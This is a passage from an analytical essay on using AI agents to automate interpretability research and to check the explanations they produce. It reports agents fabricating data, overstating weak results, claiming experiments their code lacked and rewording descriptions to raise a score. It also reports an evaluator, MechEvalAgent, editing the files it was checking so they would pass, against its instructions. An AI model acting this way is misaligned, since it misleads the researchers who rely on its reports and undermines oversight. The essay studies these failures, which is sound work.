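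| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The best agents came close to the expert reference on selectivity but reached only about half its steering score. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in causal validation. That seems unfair, because the program the agents used reported only activations, and they couldn't test steering before submitting a feature. The low scores show that a selective feature often has little control over the output, but they don't show that agents are bad at causal experiments.

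The comparison also favours the experts because they used the benchmark's scoring texts to select most of the reference features, whereas the agents never saw those texts.

A high steering score isn't always good either, because the formula doesn't measure whether the answers still make sense. For real estate listings, Kimi K3 once chose a feature that scored 94.4, compared with 39.4 for the expert feature, but GPT-4o judged 52.5% of the answers steered with Kimi K3's feature to be broken or incoherent.

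### Misread measurements

The agents usually found good candidates. Claude Opus 5 came across the expert feature in 57 of its 60 investigations and submitted it in 25. In another 27, it measured the expert feature and then chose a different one. A different feature can do as well or better on some scores, so these choices weren't necessarily mistakes. But in some cases the agents' choices contradicted their own measurements.

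In one investigation, Opus 5 sensibly tested a candidate feature for Portuguese by writing the same sentence in three languages. The feature's activation was 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. Opus 5 submitted it as the Portuguese feature even though it was most active on English, and scored 13.9 overall. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it looked for a feature that represents descriptions of symptoms. Its candidate had an activation of 70.25 on a patient's medical history that mentioned no symptoms, but GLM-5.2 treated this as negligible in its report.

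Opus 5 did much better with the concept of cats. One candidate feature had an activation of 32.92 on a sentence about a cat, but Opus 5 also tested it on "Copycat killer" (44.00) and "Catalytic converter" (24.54). It concluded that the feature was detecting the letters "cat" and rejected it. The procedure supplied neither phrase, so this is a small example of the ingenuity that fixed algorithms lack.

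The same model could therefore think of a clever control in one investigation and ignore a plain result in another. Ignoring a result should be the easier error to fix, because a simple program could flag any feature that is more active on a control than on the intended text and require the agent to justify submitting it.

Writing more texts did not reliably raise an agent's score. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 115 texts per investigation and Kimi K3 averaged 39, but Kimi K3 scored higher.

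### Revising a description

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, by Arnau Marin-Llobet and Javier Ferrando, describes InterpAgent, a system that finds features and explains them. If a user asks for features related to Spanish, for example, one part compares activations on groups of prompts and uses statistical tests to pick out features that distinguish Spanish from the rest. A second part proposes competing descriptions of a feature. It tests each description on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that should not, ranks the descriptions on seven measures, and revises them where they did badly.

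Some individual results are promising. The agent first described one feature in a Gemma-2 model as being about understanding technology and troubleshooting, and its revisions added that the texts were in informal French. For another feature, the descriptions "coding snippets and equations" and "medical research" remained about equally good, so the agent reported that the feature probably has more than one meaning. The search component also works on ordinary neurons. In a transformer with mostly zero weights, it found neurons for Python syntax that other researchers had identified by hand.

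The main statistical result is much less convincing. A revised description ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude Sonnet 4. But each original description was ranked against four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. With GPT-4o mini the figure was only 64%, which means the original ranked first nearly twice as often as chance would predict. These results don't show that revision improves descriptions. Comparing the original with the final revision alone would be a fairer test.

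### Goodfire's experience

Everyday research often lacks the well-defined questions that benchmarks give agents. Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025) describes several months of using agents for interpretability research. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, has held talks with OpenAI about an acquisition or partnership. It therefore has a commercial interest in presenting this research as promising, so the agent failures it describes are more informative than its success stories. The models Goodfire mentions, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind current ones.

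Goodfire asked its agent, Scribe, to find interesting features in Evo 2, a model of DNA. One feature it found is active on genes for ribosomal RNA, and Goodfire's own researchers had already reported it. Goodfire thinks agents benefit from knowing many fields. A machine learning specialist might see nothing special in a model that behaves differently at the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA, but an agent will recognise them as the three stop codons, which mark where the code for a protein ends. Goodfire also found that agents were surprisingly good at proposing follow-up experiments, and that several agents could usefully try different approaches to the same question.

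The agents' main failing was excessive optimism. When a bug prevented one agent from getting the data it needed, the agent made up data showing the trend it expected. Agents described poor results as "meaningful signal", or reported only the one input in a hundred that worked. They also accepted suspicious results, such as 100% accuracy, that came from errors in their own code. Research has no equivalent of the tests programmers run to check whether software works, and the agents lacked an experienced researcher's sense of when a result is too good to be true.

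Goodfire found that having a second model criticise the first model's work helped somewhat. GPT-5, for example, caught an error in an experiment that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. Human review was still the main bottleneck. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan (2025) similarly concluded that the difficulty had moved from getting agents to run experiments to reviewing their work and deciding whether to trust it.

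### Whether hypotheses are still the human part

Casper argued in 2023 that generating hypotheses is the bottleneck in mechanistic interpretability. Agents can now generate many of them, including some that took people considerable thought a few years ago, such as that a head is a backup. But most of the hypotheses in these studies concern a single component or feature and draw on familiar ideas. AgenticInterpBench also specifies which components to explain. Neither benchmark requires an agent to discover an unfamiliar algorithm, as Nanda did when he worked out how a network adds with sines and cosines.

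In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom. A person supplies a topic, and the agents search a database of 13,000 studies, propose a mechanism, test it with methods chosen from a library of 32, and revise it. In one project, agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 studied how language models handle false beliefs. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model should answer "New Jersey" when asked where the final is and "Los Angeles" when asked where James believes it is.

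In the small model Pythia-1B, Mechanist's agents found that disabling one attention head lowered accuracy on questions about the belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on questions about reality stayed at 71%. Disabling a different group of heads lowered accuracy on questions about reality from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on questions about the belief to 100%. Disabling random heads changed little. The agents concluded that the model has separate "belief heads" for the two kinds of question.

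These experiments are good evidence about which heads matter, but they also fit a simpler explanation, in which the first head just copies an answer from the prompt and the second group recalls facts. A model that could not recall facts and always repeated the answer in the prompt would get every question about James's belief right and every question about the final wrong, which is close to what happened when the agents disabled the second group. Someone would have to think of prompts that separate the two explanations, such as ones that mention a second city without saying that anyone believes it is the answer.

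Mechanist's hypotheses also scored higher than Claude Code's for novelty, impact and testability, but GPT-5.6 Sol gave those scores, and a hypothesis can score well on all three and still be false. The evaluation of its experiments is stronger. The team asked the agents to test the main claim of each of 16 published papers without giving them the papers. Three human experts gave Mechanist 83% for experimental design and 87% for analysis. Mechanist scored about 9 to 13 points higher than Claude Code on each of the four aspects they graded. So agents with a good set of tools can do fairly well at testing a claim that someone else supplies. Wang and colleagues still recommend that people set the goals and the criteria for judging the results.

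AI agents quickly propose plausible mechanisms but often fail to design the experiment that would distinguish a plausible mechanism from the true one. Designing that experiment requires thinking of a rival explanation, which is itself a hypothesis, so weak testing is partly due to a shortage of ideas. It therefore no longer seems right to leave hypotheses to researchers and testing to machines.

Newer models may do better. Companies have released stronger models than any in these studies, including Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) discusses both. On SAEScientist-Bench, agents built on more capable models generally had higher overall scores (rank correlation 0.8). But the gains between versions were small. Claude Opus 5 scored 2.8 points more than Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.9 points more than GPT-5.5. The best agent was still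 almost 20 points behind the expert reference.

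## How to check an explanation produced by a machine

When agents can produce explanations cheaply, most of the work is in finding out which ones are true. Khan and colleagues' agent cost less than two dollars per small circuit. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) found in *The Story is Not the Science* that human experts needed an average of 2.2 hours to check one piece of interpretability research. At that rate, checking a thousand pieces would take 2,200 hours, which is more than most people work in a year. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, calls this the verification gap and notes that such systems can release results faster than anyone verifies the individual claims.

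Goodfire calls the backlog of unreviewed results "validation debt", but considers it fairly harmless in research because people can work on related questions in the meantime. This is true only as long as nobody relies on those results. Someone who wants to use an explanation to decide whether a model is safe has to check it first.

The obvious shortcut is to test an agent on circuits that people have already explained. If its answers match theirs, one might trust it on new circuits.

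### Comparing an agent with published work

Haklay and colleagues tried this in March 2026 with an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They collected six published circuits with between 8 and 64 components each: IOI in GPT-2 small, IOI in Pythia-160M, Greater-Than, and one circuit each for completing acronyms, recalling an object's colour and tracking which object is in which box.

The agent received 20 prompts and a list of the components, so it didn't have to localise them. It studied one component at a time. In each round it read the latest results, proposed several hypotheses and chose the next experiments, often on prompts it had written itself. It could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens and patch activations. It averaged 4.5 rounds per component and made 6,382 tool calls in total. Claude then grouped the components that seemed to have the same function.

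To score the results, GPT-5 read each of the agent's descriptions and picked the published description that fitted it best. The agent got credit if researchers had given the chosen description to the same component.

As a baseline, the team gave the same Claude model a fixed set of experimental results and had it describe each component in a single pass. Both systems agreed with the published work fairly often but not consistently, and the agent did about as well as the baseline. Either the agent's experiments added very little, or the scoring couldn't detect what they added.

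The scoring was coarse because each circuit had only two to seven published descriptions to choose from. Greater-Than had two, one for its four MLP layers and one for its eight attention heads, so even a vague description would probably have matched the right one.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. Researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

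They found a similar problem in the circuit that tracks objects in boxes. The original paper labeled 40 heads "value fetchers", meaning that they attend to the object in the box the prompt asks about. Only 12 of the 40 attended most to the right object in more than half of 500 examples, and one did so in only 2%. An agent that accurately described a head that doesn't fit the label would lose credit for disagreeing with it.

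Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. While studying a name-mover head in GPT-2 small, the agent wrote sentences about a company and a client to see whether the head works for things other than people. It concluded that the head is specialised for human names. The published description doesn't cover this, so comparing answers can't establish whether this conclusion is right. The agent also gets no credit for thinking of the experiment, which the single-pass baseline couldn't have run.

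More fundamentally, the model may have memorized the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it correctly listed all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads by layer and number. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled parts of the circuit.

Claude's recognition of the task was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned it during the analysis, mostly used different terms from the original paper, and still got some heads wrong. A model can also guess an explanation without remembering a particular paper. Claude did not recognise the circuit for objects in boxes, but it guessed a broadly similar algorithm from one example prompt.

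### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude was using the experiments at all, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results before it saw them. They randomly rearranged the numbers in each result, such as the attention that a head gives to each word, and blended the rearranged version with the original:

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{original} + \alpha\cdot\text{scrambled}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model receives the true results, and at $\alpha = 1$ only scrambled ones. If it were reciting the IOI paper from memory, its accuracy should stay about the same as $\alpha$ increases.

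Accuracy changed little up to about $\alpha = 0.7$ and then dropped substantially, for both the agent and the baseline, so memory alone can't explain their performance. The result below that point is harder to interpret, because the model might have relied on memory or might have detected the pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.02 to each other word, and the scrambling moves the 0.8 to "store". At $\alpha = 0.6$, "Mary" gets 0.33 and "store" gets 0.49, so the head appears to favour the wrong word. But if the scrambling moves the 0.8 to a different word in each prompt, only the correct name gets high attention in every prompt.

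The drop doesn't rule out memory either. Real results might cue the model to recall a circuit described in its training data, and scrambling them would remove that cue as well as the evidence. A cleaner test is to use circuits that cannot be in the training data, as Khan and colleagues did with their compiled transformers.

### Swapping the weights of two heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change what the model predicts. They exchange the weights that determine where each head attends (the query and key weights, or KQ) and, separately, those that determine what it copies (the output and value weights, or OV). The distance between two heads is

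$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far each swap moves the model's next-token probabilities, over 40 examples.

A program then uses these distances to judge a proposed grouping. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

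$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

which is close to 1 if the head is much more like its own group and negative if it would fit better elsewhere. The table gives the average over all heads in each circuit. The agent and the baseline each produced 15 groupings per circuit, so it shows both their mean and their best.

| Circuit | Random | Experts | Agent, mean (best) | Single pass, mean (best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
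| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) |

The experts' groupings scored well above random ones on every circuit. The two automated systems usually scored in between, though their scores varied widely from run to run. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree better with the experts' groupings. The exception was IOI in Pythia-160M, where score and agreement were almost unrelated. A program could therefore generate several groupings and keep the one with the best score, without a human.

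However, the test covers only how the heads are grouped. An agent could sort them perfectly, describe every group wrongly and still get the top score. The distance also makes two heads that barely affect the output look alike whatever they do, since swapping them changes little. It could miss that two heads in different layers do the same job if their inputs are encoded differently, because swapping their weights would break both. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept, and it doesn't apply to MLP layers.

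### Checking the code as well as the report

Many errors are basic and involve no subtle question of mechanism. For example, an agent may not have done what its report claims. Bai, Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *MechEvalAgent*, describe agents that reported ablation studies (experiments that disable components) when their code contained none. In another case, an agent's "validation" only checked whether each head was on the list it was allowed to choose from.

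A reviewer who reads only the report can't catch this. Bai and colleagues therefore built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator based on Claude Code that also examines the plan, the code and the data. It works through a checklist in three parts:

1. **Coherence:** whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions.
2. **Reproducibility:** whether the code runs, and whether a fresh session of the model gets the same results without seeing the report.
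3. **Generalisability:** whether the findings hold for another model or for new data.

Withholding the report in the second part matters because a model that knew the expected result might copy it.

The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 projects. Ten were an agent's attempts to replicate known results, ten were an agent's investigations of open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm, and ten were published human work. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure. But the checklist is strict, and a project could fail the reproducibility part for something as minor as repeating a block of code.

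MechEvalAgent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 failures the experts had identified, plus 51 they had missed. It usually took less than half an hour to check an agent's project and about an hour to check a human's. Versions that couldn't read the code or couldn't run it agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time.

In one replication of the IOI work, the agent's circuit retained −4.2% of the original performance, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the circuit. It may have known the published result and written its conclusion to match. In another project, disabling the supposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as disabling random components.

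In one of the 20 failures that only the experts found, a report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13, as though this were the average over the whole task, but the number came from a single translation exercise. This kind of error seems to be common. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents and found that most of the unsupported numbers were real values that the agents had attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Checking that a number appears somewhere in the agent's files would catch almost none of these errors. A program has to trace the number to the result it is supposed to describe.

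MechEvalAgent's figures warrant some caution. The human experts were three of the paper's authors, and each project had only one expert reviewer. MechEvalAgent reviewed each project three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, so it had more chances than the experts to find problems.

An explanation can also pass these checks and still be false. Mechanist's experiments on "belief heads" could be reproducible, but rerunning the code would not rule out the simpler explanation of what those heads do.

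### Who checks the checker

Chenhao Tan, who helped develop MechEvalAgent, argued in November 2025 that automation will not advance interpretability unless evaluation is at least partly automated. Otherwise, agents would just produce more work for human reviewers to check. Tan also admitted that nobody knows how to evaluate an evaluator like MechEvalAgent. Any agent used to check it would also need to be checked.

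In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. The team had to restrict its access to the files and track changes to them. The choice of evaluator also affects the results. In *Beyond fabrication*, a second AI judge ranked the agents' developers in the same order as the first but passed twice as many papers.

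Adding more evaluators helps only if they make different mistakes. MechEvalAgent missed 23% of the failures that the experts found. Two evaluators that each missed 23% independently would both miss about 5%, but two copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same failures. Still, a model's criticism of its own work can be useful. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a human expert objected mainly that the agent in one project had generalised too far from limited experiments, and the agent made much the same point in its final review of its own work.

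A check that doesn't depend on another model's opinion can end the regress. People could plant known errors in a set of explanations and measure how many an evaluator catches, though the evaluator may be better at catching planted errors than natural ones. People could also review a random sample. Checking 50 out of a thousand explanations would take about 110 hours at the experts' pace. If ten of the 50 were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 10% and 33%. That range is enough to decide whether to trust the evaluator in general, but the sample doesn't identify the other wrong explanations.

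### Standards of success

All of this assumes some standard for what makes an explanation good. Researchers have used or proposed four main ones:

| Standard | An explanation succeeds if | Can a program apply it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth | It matches a mechanism that people built into the network | Mostly, once people have built the network |
| Prediction | It correctly predicts what happens on new inputs | Yes, once someone has chosen the inputs |
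| Intervention | Changing the part has the effect it predicts | Yes, if it predicts a specific effect |
| Helping experts | People find more errors with it than without it | No |

Comparing an explanation with a known correct answer gives the clearest result, which is why AgenticInterpBench does this. A program can check exactly whether an agent chose the right label for a component, but comparing two descriptions in ordinary language requires a language model or a person. Researchers can't apply this test directly to networks that learned their own methods, but they can come closer by training a realistic model to have a hidden goal and challenging an agent to find it, as *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends.

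Researchers can use predictions to test explanations of any network. The same essay suggests predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda says he wants such objective tasks because researchers can very easily fool themselves. But a program can get high scores on a badly designed prediction test without having a correct explanation of the network.

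Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found an extreme example in the standard tests for descriptions of SAE features. In one of these tests, a language model reads a description and a text with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. If the feature is active in the text, the software marks the tokens where it is most active; otherwise it marks a fixed, usually larger, number of tokens. For features from GPT-2 small, texts where the feature was active had an average of 1.9 marks, compared with 3.6 in the others.

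Chen wrote a rule that counts the marks and doesn't use the description. Given the fixed number, the rule was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over the two kinds of text), compared with 83.8% for the language models. A version that used only the marks was right 90.2% of the time on new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and didn't show that published rankings of SAEs were wrong. But since a rule can score higher without using the description, a score of 84% is poor evidence that the description is good.

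Chen recommends reporting each score next to the best score from a rule of this kind, and testing the same scorer with descriptions shuffled between features. This is simple to automate. The descriptions clearly mattered in a test on texts without these giveaways, where one model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right description and 0.013 when it had the wrong one.

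Careful descriptions can also get low prediction scores. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sets of descriptions for 27 features of a small Gemma model. When a language model used them to predict which texts would activate each feature, it was right 58% of the time with human experts' descriptions, 81% with an agent's, and 85% with those from Delphi, a standard program that labels features in one pass. One expert had written that a feature responds to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word activates it in each phrase. That description scored 59%, while Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%.

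Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' descriptions were better because they covered the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total. They also think the extra detail confused the scorer. This is plausible, although the experts followed criteria the two researchers had set. The scores also affected how the agent behaved. On one feature, it reworded its description 45 times to raise its score by about 2%, without running another experiment.

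Intervention is a stricter test because it measures how a part affects the output. A program can run some interventions, such as causal scrubbing, without a researcher. But an intervention can seem to support a wrong explanation. For example, experiments on group operations seemed to support the coset explanation in a network that could not have been using cosets. An intervention is more informative if the explanation also predicts what should stay the same.

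Fazl Barez of Oxford University proposes the fourth standard in a January 2026 research agenda, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. Suppose an AI system advises a doctor against surgery for a 72-year-old patient because it gives too much weight to age. A good explanation would reveal this mistake so that the doctor could ask for a correction. An explanation fails if it persuades the doctor to accept a wrong answer.

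Barez proposes measuring this by planting defects in models, such as biases, false facts or hidden triggers for bad behaviour, and counting how many the experts find. Comparison groups would get either no explanation or the model's own account of its reasoning. The study would also need to count false alarms, because experts would catch every error if an explanation made them suspicious of everything. Asking the experts whether the explanations helped is less reliable, because people who know they are in a study may say they are satisfied even if they weren't helped. The proposal has no results yet.

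Barez also treats the outcome of a correction as ground truth, so an explanation counts as having found the right parts if changing them fixes the problem. A successful fix is not enough evidence by itself, because a part that seems to represent age might really represent medical risk in general. Removing it would fix the age bias but also stop the system from considering legitimate risks. Barez therefore wants to test for side effects, and suggests telling the two explanations apart beforehand with cases such as a young patient who has many risk factors.

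One step in the proposal is circular. To remove the influence of hair colour, for example, the system would adjust the model's weights until a second model, which reads the first model's activations, answered "no" when asked whether hair colour mattered. It would then confirm the correction by asking the second model again on new cases. But the adjustment might only have trained the first model to produce activations that get a "no". A better test would be to change the patient's hair colour in the input and see whether the recommendation changes, which a program could do without help.

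Measuring whether explanations help doctors would still require doctors, as well as a control like Chen's shuffled descriptions, since almost any list of medical factors might prompt a doctor to think again. If doctors caught just as many errors with explanations taken from other patients' cases, the explanations would be useful as reminders but wouldn't be evidence of what the model had computed.

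## Whether automation lets interpretability keep pace with AI capabilities

Companies release new models every few months, and the people who most need explanations are those deciding whether a new model is safe to use. An explanation that takes two years comes too late for them. Many researchers hope that automation will solve this problem. The strongest version of their argument has four premises:

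1. People working by hand cannot analyse the most capable models as fast as companies build them.
2. Automated analysis can grow, because it runs on compute, which people can buy, and because the AI systems that do it keep improving.
3. The results are reliable enough to act on.
4. AI speeds up interpretability at least as much as it speeds up the development of more capable models.

The argument is attractive because each new model, though it may be harder to explain than the last, is also a better researcher. But if capabilities and interpretability research speed up equally, interpretability only keeps its relative position, which is far behind. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

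Hardly anyone disputes that analysis by hand is too slow. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the team found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task, but these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

### Nanda's and Amodei's versions

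In his list of open problems from around the start of 2023, Nanda guessed that the most realistic way to understand superhuman systems was to gradually automate interpretability using weaker systems, while making sure that people understood those systems and that their goals matched what people wanted. Each understood system would help explain a somewhat stronger one.

Researchers have automated a good deal since then without meeting the condition, because the agents in recent studies run on Claude, GPT and Gemini models whose mechanisms are mostly unexplained. People judge these agents by their results, as they would a human colleague, and that works only where someone can check the results.

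Nanda has become less hopeful about fully understanding models. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision for the field is "probably dead". In the interview, quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda said the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to get the robust guarantees some people want. He still thinks partial understanding is useful, and his team at Google DeepMind now works on that.

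In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He wrote that the field had been trying to create something like a very precise MRI scanner that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model" (quoted in Reece, 2025). According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, he was optimistic about achieving this in five to ten years. He also worried that AI might advance too fast to leave that much time.

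Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that Amodei has since called for companies to coordinate on the pace of frontier development. Slower development would help interpretability keep up even if automation didn't help. It would also make the argument above less important, because the fourth premise matters most when nobody controls how fast capabilities grow.

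### What more compute buys

More compute helps with localisation, because a search program that works on one model usually works on a larger one if it can run for longer. But a larger model also contains more to explain, and the number of possible combinations of components grows faster than the number of components. If a model has twice as many heads as GPT-2 small, describing each head separately would take twice as much work, but testing every pair would take about four times as much and testing every set of three about eight times as much.

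A researcher with a good idea of how a circuit works can test the few combinations that matter instead of all of them, as people did with the backup heads. Such ideas become more valuable as models grow. If AI systems supply them, automation can more than make up for the larger search, but compute alone probably can't.

AI systems have been getting better at supplying ideas, but slowly by the best available measure, SAEScientist-Bench. The newest Claude Opus and GPT models did only slightly better on it than their predecessors, though the benchmark is quite narrow. AI systems have improved much faster at some other kinds of research over the same period, so they could improve suddenly here too.

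Some tools, such as a detector for induction heads, carry over from one model to the next, but people have to train a new dictionary of features or natural language autoencoder for each model. If developers release models more often, this training takes up a larger share of the computing budget, even when the method has become no harder to apply.

### The part that stays human

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an interpretability project takes 100 days. AI makes 80 days' worth of the work 100 times faster, and people do the other 20 days' worth as before. The project now takes 20 + 0.8 = 20.8 days, so it is only about 4.8 times faster. In general, if a share $h$ of the original time stays human and the rest becomes $m$ times faster, the whole speeds up by

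$$S = \frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{m}}$$

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law. The speed-up can never exceed $1/h$, which is 5 in the example, however fast the machines become.

| Share that stays human | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 91.0 |
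| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the top row, making the machines ten times faster, from 100 to 1,000, barely increases the overall speed, while halving the human share nearly doubles it. A laboratory in this position should therefore focus on reducing the work that people still do, which in interpretability is mostly reviewing results and deciding what to study.

There is some evidence that human time already limits AI-assisted work in general. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did, and concluded that human attention has become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Many have built tools that summarise or monitor the agents' work, which reduces the reading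 but leaves employees dependent on the tools.

The bound stops applying in several situations, most obviously when AI takes over the human part and $h$ falls towards zero. That could happen gradually, and the table suggests that most of the benefit would come at the end. If the rest of the work is 100 times faster, reducing the human share from 20% to 10% adds about 4 to the speed-up, while reducing it from 1% to zero adds about 50.

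People can also keep their workload from growing with the amount of analysis by reviewing a random sample. Experts take about 110 hours to review 50 explanations, whether the full set contains 1,000 or 100,000. That averages 6.6 minutes of human time per explanation in the smaller set and 4 seconds in the larger one, although reviewing a sample only gives an estimate of the error rate.

Hiring also helps, because the formula describes a single project with a fixed team, and 50 reviewers can handle more projects than five. Finally, automation changes which projects are worth doing. The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks, but they might replace a task that needs much human thought with a huge search that needs little. In the work on group operations, for instance, once someone had noticed one coset, a program could test every subgroup against every neuron.

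Automation helps interpretability keep pace with AI capabilities only if its results can be trusted. A company could stop reviewing agents' explanations today and get results very quickly, but with an unknown number of errors. The evidence so far is that these explanations still need checking and that automated checkers miss a substantial share of the errors experts find. Better checking would therefore speed up interpretability more than faster agents would.

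The same arithmetic applies to capabilities research, and interpretability keeps pace only if it speeds up at least as much. Suppose people still do 10% of the work in capabilities research and 20% in interpretability, and automation makes the rest 100 times faster in both. Capabilities research would speed up 9.2 times and interpretability 4.8 times, so interpretability would fall further behind despite speeding up. These shares are invented, but there is a reason to expect interpretability to need more human work. Researchers can often measure whether a change in training improved a model, but they have no equally good score for an explanation of a circuit.

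### Research with a score to improve

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that already help to build their successors can help alignment researchers just as much. The best evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner that Anthropic published in August 2026. They gave agents ten common faults of language models to fix, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). The agents did nearly all of this safety research, but it was not interpretability research, because they changed the models' behaviour by training and didn't have to explain that behaviour.

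For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a way to train the fault out, and wrote up the method before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the outcome and posted it to a leaderboard that all five could read. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving.

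The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed}_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The program measured progress on each benchmark as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, so a model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap. For each fault, it took the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting a quirk of one test. When the researchers let agents improve only one benchmark, the results did not generalise.

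The agents' methods worked on all ten faults. In each case the top method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held up on models up to 4.7 times larger. A second safeguard disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but it could detect only large drops. All ten top methods made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. For five of the faults, the drop was 9.5 to 12 points.

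Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same benchmarks. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

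The comparison gave the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts per fault, some of which will have scored well by luck. A researcher allowed 150 attempts would surely have done better too, but would have needed far longer than two days. The result therefore shows that the agents are faster, but it is weaker evidence that they have better ideas.

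More surprisingly, agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs where they started from a human idea. At least for this kind of problem, the experts' insight added little that the agents couldn't find in the literature or by trial and error.

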